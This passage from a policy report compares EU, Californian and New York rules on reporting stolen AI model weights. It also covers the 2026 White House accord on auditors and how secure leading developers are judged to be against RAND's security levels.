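The laws differ most in what they require after a theft. Under the EU Code, a company has five days to report a serious security breach, including the exfiltration of weights. California requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". If a spy copied a model and used it for research, the theft would therefore call for a report under the EU Code but perhaps not under California law. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered more thefts, because it counted those that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had yet been hurt.

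METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53, though METR warns that it may not fully comply with either. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) went further and proposed that a government agency be able to act on developers' test results.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

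The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before an audit standard is agreed. If the standards cover access to weights, an auditor could examine information missing from every published framework, such as the real number of people with access and the results of theft exercises. If they cover only whether a company has written policies, the audits will add little to the EU and Californian requirements. Since the accord is voluntary, its effect also depends on whether auditors may publish bad results.

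An earlier federal framework, from August 2026, dealt more directly with insiders. The framework is not public, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that during a 30-day government review, companies would keep a new model in a high-security environment, log access to it in detail and limit their own employees' use of it.

### How secure are developers now?

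The independent estimates, Thiergart's from 2025 and the *Financial Times* report of December 2026, put most leading developers at or somewhat below SL3, but the evidence for both is weak. Thiergart's is an informal guess from a talk, and the newspaper's comes from two unnamed people. Nobody has published an audit of a frontier developer against RAND's levels. Giving a whole company a single level also hides differences between its systems, which matter because a thief needs to steal only the least protected copy.

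Anthropic's own reports are better evidence that it falls short of SL3. RAND's insider at that level is someone like a disgruntled researcher with significant access. That person fits Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider, whom its program isn't meant to stop. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made no comparable admission, which may mean that they are more secure or only that they publish less. Any of the three could publish how many theft exercises it ran in a year, how many succeeded, and how long they took to detect. This would be better evidence and wouldn't help a thief.
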